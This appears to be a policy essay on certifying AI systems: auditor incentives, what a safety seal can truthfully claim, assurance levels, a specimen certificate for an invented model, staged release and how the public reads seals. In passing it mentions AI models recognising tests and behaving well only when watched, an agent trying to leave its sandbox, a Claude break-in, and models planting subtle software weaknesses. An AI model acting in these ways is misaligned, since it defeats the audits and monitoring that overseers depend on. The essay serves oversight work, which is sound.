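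Insurers may not be ready for this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. Unforeseen failures are especially hard to price because there are no past claims to learn from. An insurer that charges too little for covering a rare catastrophe can still profit for years, and when the catastrophe happens, it doesn't pay for losses above the policy's limit.

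Assessors also have personal reasons to please AI companies that might later hire them. Barnes writes that the companies' soaring pay makes it harder for METR to recruit, and the same salaries could tempt evaluators who hope to join a company to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. In such a small field, a long wait could keep assessors from hiring the people who best understand how developers work. A shorter ban on assessing one's former employer would do less damage.

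They also propose an inspectorate for auditors, modelled on the body that the United States created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of public companies. That body decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. An AI inspectorate could repeat a random sample of assessors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and give assessors models with planted faults. It would also need to impose penalties larger than the profits from leniency.

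An inspectorate couldn't tell whether an assessor had missed a failure that no one yet knew about, but it could require the assessor to keep full records of what it tested, what it asked for and was refused, and which doubts it left out of the final report. If the system later failed, investigators could use those records to tell a careless assessor from an unlucky one. Careful assessors would then have less reason to fear blame for failures they couldn't have found.

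## What can a certificate or seal truthfully state?

Most customers will never read an assessor's records. They see a seal, and they could take it to mean any of three things.

| What the seal might mean | What the assessor needs to support it | After an unforeseen failure |
|---|---|---|
| The documentation is accurate and complete | The documents, the records behind them, and a way to find what the developer left out | Usually still true, unless the developer claimed to have listed every failure mode |
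| The developer followed a stated process | The written process, plus records and interviews that show what staff really did | Still true |
| The system is safe enough | An agreed limit on risk, and strong evidence that the system stays below it in use | In serious doubt |

An assessor can check documentation for accuracy by comparing each statement with the records behind it. Completeness is harder to check because the assessor has to look for things missing from the documents. Even complete documentation covers only what the developer knows, not everything that could go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, says that documents reflect a safeguard's intended design and give little idea of how it performs under stress.

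Records and interviews can establish that a developer followed a process, but a good process doesn't guarantee a safe product. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why, using safety standards for machinery. Engineers look up which measures to take for a given level of risk, and an auditor can check that they took them. The argument that those measures make the machine safe stays implicit, and it depends on assumptions, such as that safety functions are simple. This is true of a light barrier that stops a machine but not of a robot that decides how to swerve around a person, so the robot's manufacturer could take every required measure and still build a dangerous robot.

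Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, assess both the process and its results. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing-aid tool at a public agency. They didn't try to show that better processes cause better results, which they say would take long-term studies in many fields. Most people in the field believe that better processes do cause better results, and a process certificate is evidence of safety only to the extent that this belief is right.

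Customers mostly want to know whether the system is safe enough, and the claim that it is safe enough is the one an unforeseen failure undermines most. One failure doesn't strictly disprove a claim about probability, but it can make the claim very hard to believe. Suppose an assessor was 99 per cent sure that the safety argument was right and the chance of a disaster was at most one in ten million a year, but thought the chance would be one in ten a year if the argument was wrong. If a disaster happened in the first year, the odds would be about 10,000 to one that the argument was wrong.

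### What three existing schemes certify

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to manage AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), is for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's processes, not any particular model, so a certified company could release an unsafe model without making the certificate false. Kim and colleagues count ISO/IEC 42001 among tools that organisations mainly use internally.

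AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), applies to a specific system or product, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*. The audit firm Schellman says an assessment starts with deciding which of a company's agents to cover and typically takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another auditor, says the auditor writes the report and AIUC issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months and depends on technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that holds one.

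AIUC-1's requirements, as LatticeFlow AI reproduces them, include third-party tests for harmful outputs such as high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception. AIUC-1 therefore combines a statement about process with some evidence about safety, but that evidence covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has named. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes the certificate modestly, as a sign that an organisation has implemented and tested controls on risk. That description would still be true if a new kind of failure appeared, and the frequent tests give assessors a chance to start looking for it.

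UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, lists topics that a safety case has to address. In the standard's scope, UL (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and expects engineers to add topics. The scope also excludes the question of how much risk society should accept.

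Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that whoever assesses conformance with UL 4600 must be independent but can work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, and reports how far it conforms without revealing its contents. This statement about documentation is more useful than most because the developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable, but a safety case can cover every required topic and still reach the wrong conclusion.

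### Planning for hazards that nobody has listed

Standards for self-driving cars explicitly address unknown hazards. ISO 21448 covers cases where a car causes harm even though nothing has broken. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), this can happen because engineers left something out of the requirements or because the technology has limits. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes this explicit treatment of unknown hazards as the original feature of ISO 21448.

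Since engineers can't list the unknown scenarios, they estimate the risk that remains. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the steps. Engineers set criteria for acceptable residual risk, test whether the risk from unknown scenarios meets them, and write an argument for release. Once the cars are on the road, the engineers monitor whether the estimate was accurate. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they evaluate known scenarios explicitly but rely on statistics-based testing for unknown ones.

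Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that testing can give high confidence before release if there are many rare hazards. Suppose ten hazards each arise once in 100 million miles. If engineers collect 100 million miles of driving data, about four of the ten will probably not appear in it. Together, those four would arise about once every 25 million miles. A car would still have about a two-in-three chance of completing a ten-million-mile road test without meeting any of them.

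Koopman and Wagner would accept less confidence in a car's safety at release in exchange for strict monitoring afterwards. The developer would still need good reason to expect the car to be safe, and couldn't justify lower standards by saying that later updates would fix the problems. This is reasonable if the developer keeps its side of the bargain, but the monitoring starts only after the developer has the release it wanted.

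UL 4600 makes such monitoring part of the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measurement to a claim, as explained in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). For example, engineers might claim that a car rarely has to brake hard for pedestrians and set a limit on emergency stops per thousand miles. If the cars exceed the limit, the claim is false and the engineers have to find out why. They might reduce the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. Staying within the limit doesn't prove the claim, because the measurement may miss some violations.

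UL 4600 requires developers to track warning signs, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly, rather than only count accidents. Edge Case Research's *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) includes the broader question of whether field data look as expected. Checking this can show that something is wrong before anyone knows what it is.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a car crashes and none of the lower-level indicators gave a warning, the engineers know that their set of indicators was inadequate. An AI developer could similarly count the incidents that none of its monitors flagged. This count is one of the few direct measurements of unforeseen failure, but it requires a failure to have happened, and Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that the response may then come too late.

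### Grading the assessor's work

A certificate can also include a grade for how thoroughly the assessor checked. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Access | What the assessor takes on trust | Deception it could detect | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of testing several model versions, with some internal documents | Most of what the developer says | None that is deliberate | Already |
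| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to systems' internals, samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews | That the samples are representative | Selective reporting of good results, but not sustained concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
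| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

The top two levels aren't yet feasible because an assessor would have to establish that the developer had left nothing out. To rule out a secret training run, for instance, the assessor would have to account for the developer's use of computing power, which is technically difficult. The assessor would also need to monitor systems continuously and examine valuable secrets without exposing them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both sides' information, but only on small systems that weren't in production. The dates for these levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon.

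Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and say the most advanced developers should move to AAL-2 soon. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has some features of AAL-2, though OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview.

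The levels grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the system is. One assessor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor, while another concludes at AAL-1 that a different developer's look good. The level should therefore always appear with the audit's conclusion, because customers who saw only "Level 3" on a seal would learn how hard the assessor had looked but not what the assessor had found.

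More access helps an assessor find what a developer has hidden or lost track of, such as the agents' message board at OpenAI. It helps much less with failures that have left no trace. Brundage and colleagues allow that, even at AAL-3, the best available methods for aligning models may have unknown weaknesses.

These proposals come from people with some stake in the market for audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, helps fund Brundage's institute. The distinction between thoroughness and safety is still sound.

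### A specimen certificate

The following certificate is for an invented model called Larch.

> This certificate covers Larch 2.1 as a hosted chat service with safeguards version 14. The assessor checked one claim, that the model refuses requests to write malicious software. It refused in all 6,000 independent test sessions, so with 95 per cent confidence it fails in fewer than 0.05 per cent of such sessions. The assessor did not check other harms, internal use or groups of agents. The developer denied the assessor access to training records. The model may have recognised the tests, and the developer's safety director accepts that uncertainty. This is not a finding that Larch is safe. The certificate expires on 30 June 2027. The assessor will suspend it if the developer changes the model, tools or safeguards, or after a serious incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours.

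The certificate begins with the version and setting it covers because a developer may run many versions of a model at once. An assessor can be right about the public product while the company uses a riskier version internally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the system they examined, including its filters, tools and standing instructions, is the one customers are using.

The developer also has to consider what happens if the system leaves its stated setting. In an example from UL (2023), a developer excludes snow from a self-driving car's operating conditions but still has to argue that the car can stop safely if it snows unexpectedly. A developer that certifies a model for use without internet access should similarly have to show what would happen if the model gained access, as Claude models did in Anthropic's misconfigured exercises.

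An assessor can't name every failure it didn't check for, so a certificate's exclusions have to be broad. An exclusion for "other harms", for example, includes failures that nobody has imagined. A developer could abuse this by having an assessor check one trivial claim and exclude everything else, which would make the certificate true but nearly useless. Customers have to compare the certified claim with how they plan to use the system, and a regulator could set a minimum list of claims that every certificate must cover.

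Refused access matters because the missing evidence might have changed the verdict. Without Larch's training records, the assessor can't tell whether training rewarded the model for behaving well only in tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that, as in financial auditing, an auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds information without a good reason. They would also let developers take disputes to arbitration, since some requests for information may be excessive.

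The 0.05 per cent figure comes from the 3/n limit for clean test records, and it applies only to sessions like those in the test. The assessor has no good way to estimate how likely it is that Larch recognised the tests, so that doubt has no number. Combining the two into a single score would hide the doubt, which is the larger problem. Naming the person who accepts the doubt makes it harder for anyone to claim later that somebody else had dealt with it.

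Brundage and colleagues would have certificates lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They concede that nobody has agreed which changes are important enough to trigger a lapse. If every edit to a model's instructions triggered one, the certificate would seldom be in force. If only a new model triggered one, the developer could give the old model powerful new tools without a review. An expiry date limits how long a certificate can stay in force after a change that nobody reports or notices, and it has to be fairly close when developers replace their models every few months.

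The reporting duty matters most for unforeseen failures, because an assessor can't suspend a certificate over an incident it hasn't heard about. The duty would work better if it also covered near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its sandbox and failed. A logo on a website looks the same after a suspension, so it should link to a public register where customers can check the certificate's current status. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar public tracker, on which an oversight body would show each company's latest audit conclusions.

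If a group of Larch agents attacked another company, every sentence of the certificate could still be true, because the assessor had excluded groups of agents from the assessment. The attack would still lead to the certificate's suspension, and the next certificate would have to address it.

### Letting failures correct the certificate

Staged release can reveal a failure while few people are exposed to it. Suppose a model has an unknown fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses. If a developer first releases the model to 1,000 people who each use it ten times a day, they will use it 300,000 times in 30 days. The fault has a 95 per cent chance of appearing in that time, and will occur about three times on average. If the developer instead releases the model to everyone, at 10 million uses a day, and takes ten days to notice the fault and withdraw the model, the fault will occur about 1,000 times.

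An assessor could issue a certificate for the small release and extend it to larger ones as evidence came in. After 300,000 uses without a failure, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. If the next stage is ten times as large, a rate just below that would still produce about 30 failures. That may be acceptable if each failure is a wrong answer on a tax form, but not if each one is a break-in at a hospital. The assessor should therefore keep the next stage small enough that the developer could tolerate the likely number of failures even if all of them were of the worst kind.

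This also assumes that early users resemble later ones. Trusted partners may never try what a criminal would, and a group of 1,000 people may include nobody who runs hundreds of agents at once. An assessor can compare how people use the model at each stage and hold back the next stage if their behaviour changes.

Incidents can improve a safety case if the developer treats them as evidence against it. Safe Autonomy recommends using incidents to fix problems before they cause a loss. For a certificate, that would mean suspending it, finding out which claim or assumption was wrong, and adding a test before restoring it. Repairing only the particular fault would leave the rest of the argument as weak as before.

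None of this helps if the first failure is a catastrophe. A fault that occurs once in 100 million uses has only a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in the small release, but at 10 million uses a day it would occur about once every ten days. If a single occurrence could start an epidemic, the certificate has to be based on evidence gathered before release, and the assessor may have to refuse to issue it.

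The approach also doesn't work if nobody notices the failure. Anthropic took about seven months to discover Claude's January 2026 break-in, which is probably longer than the Larch certificate would remain valid. A model that inserted subtle weaknesses into software could pass every stage of a release with an apparently clean record.

### Will people read any seal as "safe"?

Careful wording on a certificate may make little difference if people see the logo and assume the product is safe. The companies involved often encourage this assumption. BSI, which audits for AIUC-1, tells organisations on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that certification helps them show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for business use. When the legal AI company Harvey obtained the certificate, its head of trust described it as an answer to whether customers can trust the system "to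 act responsibly under pressure". Both claims go well beyond CompliancePoint's description of tested controls.

In Mobility Engineering's 2020 article *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a journalist predicted a similar misunderstanding but did not measure it. Consumers know UL's mark from products that have passed safety tests, so they might assume that UL 4600 sets tests for self-driving cars, when it concerns the quality of the safety argument.

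A randomised trial of nearly 3,000 American adults, published by Schwartz and Woloshin in 2011, offers better evidence. In it, 39 per cent wrongly believed that the Food and Drug Administration approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter wrongly believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Many people therefore read more into official approval than it means, even when the product and the agency are familiar.

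The same trial suggests that a short explanation can help. Participants chose between a new heartburn drug and one that had been on the market for years. Some read a brief warning that rare but serious side effects may emerge after a drug's approval. About a third of those without the warning chose the older drug, compared with just over half of those who read it. A truthful AI certificate would have to carry a similar warning about unforeseen failures. However, people may read more carefully in a survey than when buying software.

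Accountants have long studied the "expectation gap" between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. In a 1993 study in New Zealand, Porter attributed about a third of the gap to unreasonable expectations, half to duties that the public could reasonably expect but existing standards didn't require, and the rest to work that people thought auditors did badly. If AI certificates are similar, better wording would correct only part of the problem. Customers can reasonably expect a certificate to cover how agents behave in groups, and assessors should try to meet that expectation instead of only explaining why they don't.

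The objection is strongest against a bare logo, which has no room for a version, an exclusion or a date. Untrustworthy websites were more likely than others to display TRUSTe's privacy seal, so a logo can attract customers to untrustworthy companies. An assessor could refuse to license a logo and let developers display only a short statement, such as "Larch 2.1: tested for refusal to write malicious software; other harms not assessed; valid to 30 June 2027". Developers would prefer a logo, and some would go to an assessor that offered one, unless a regulator required the same wording from everyone.
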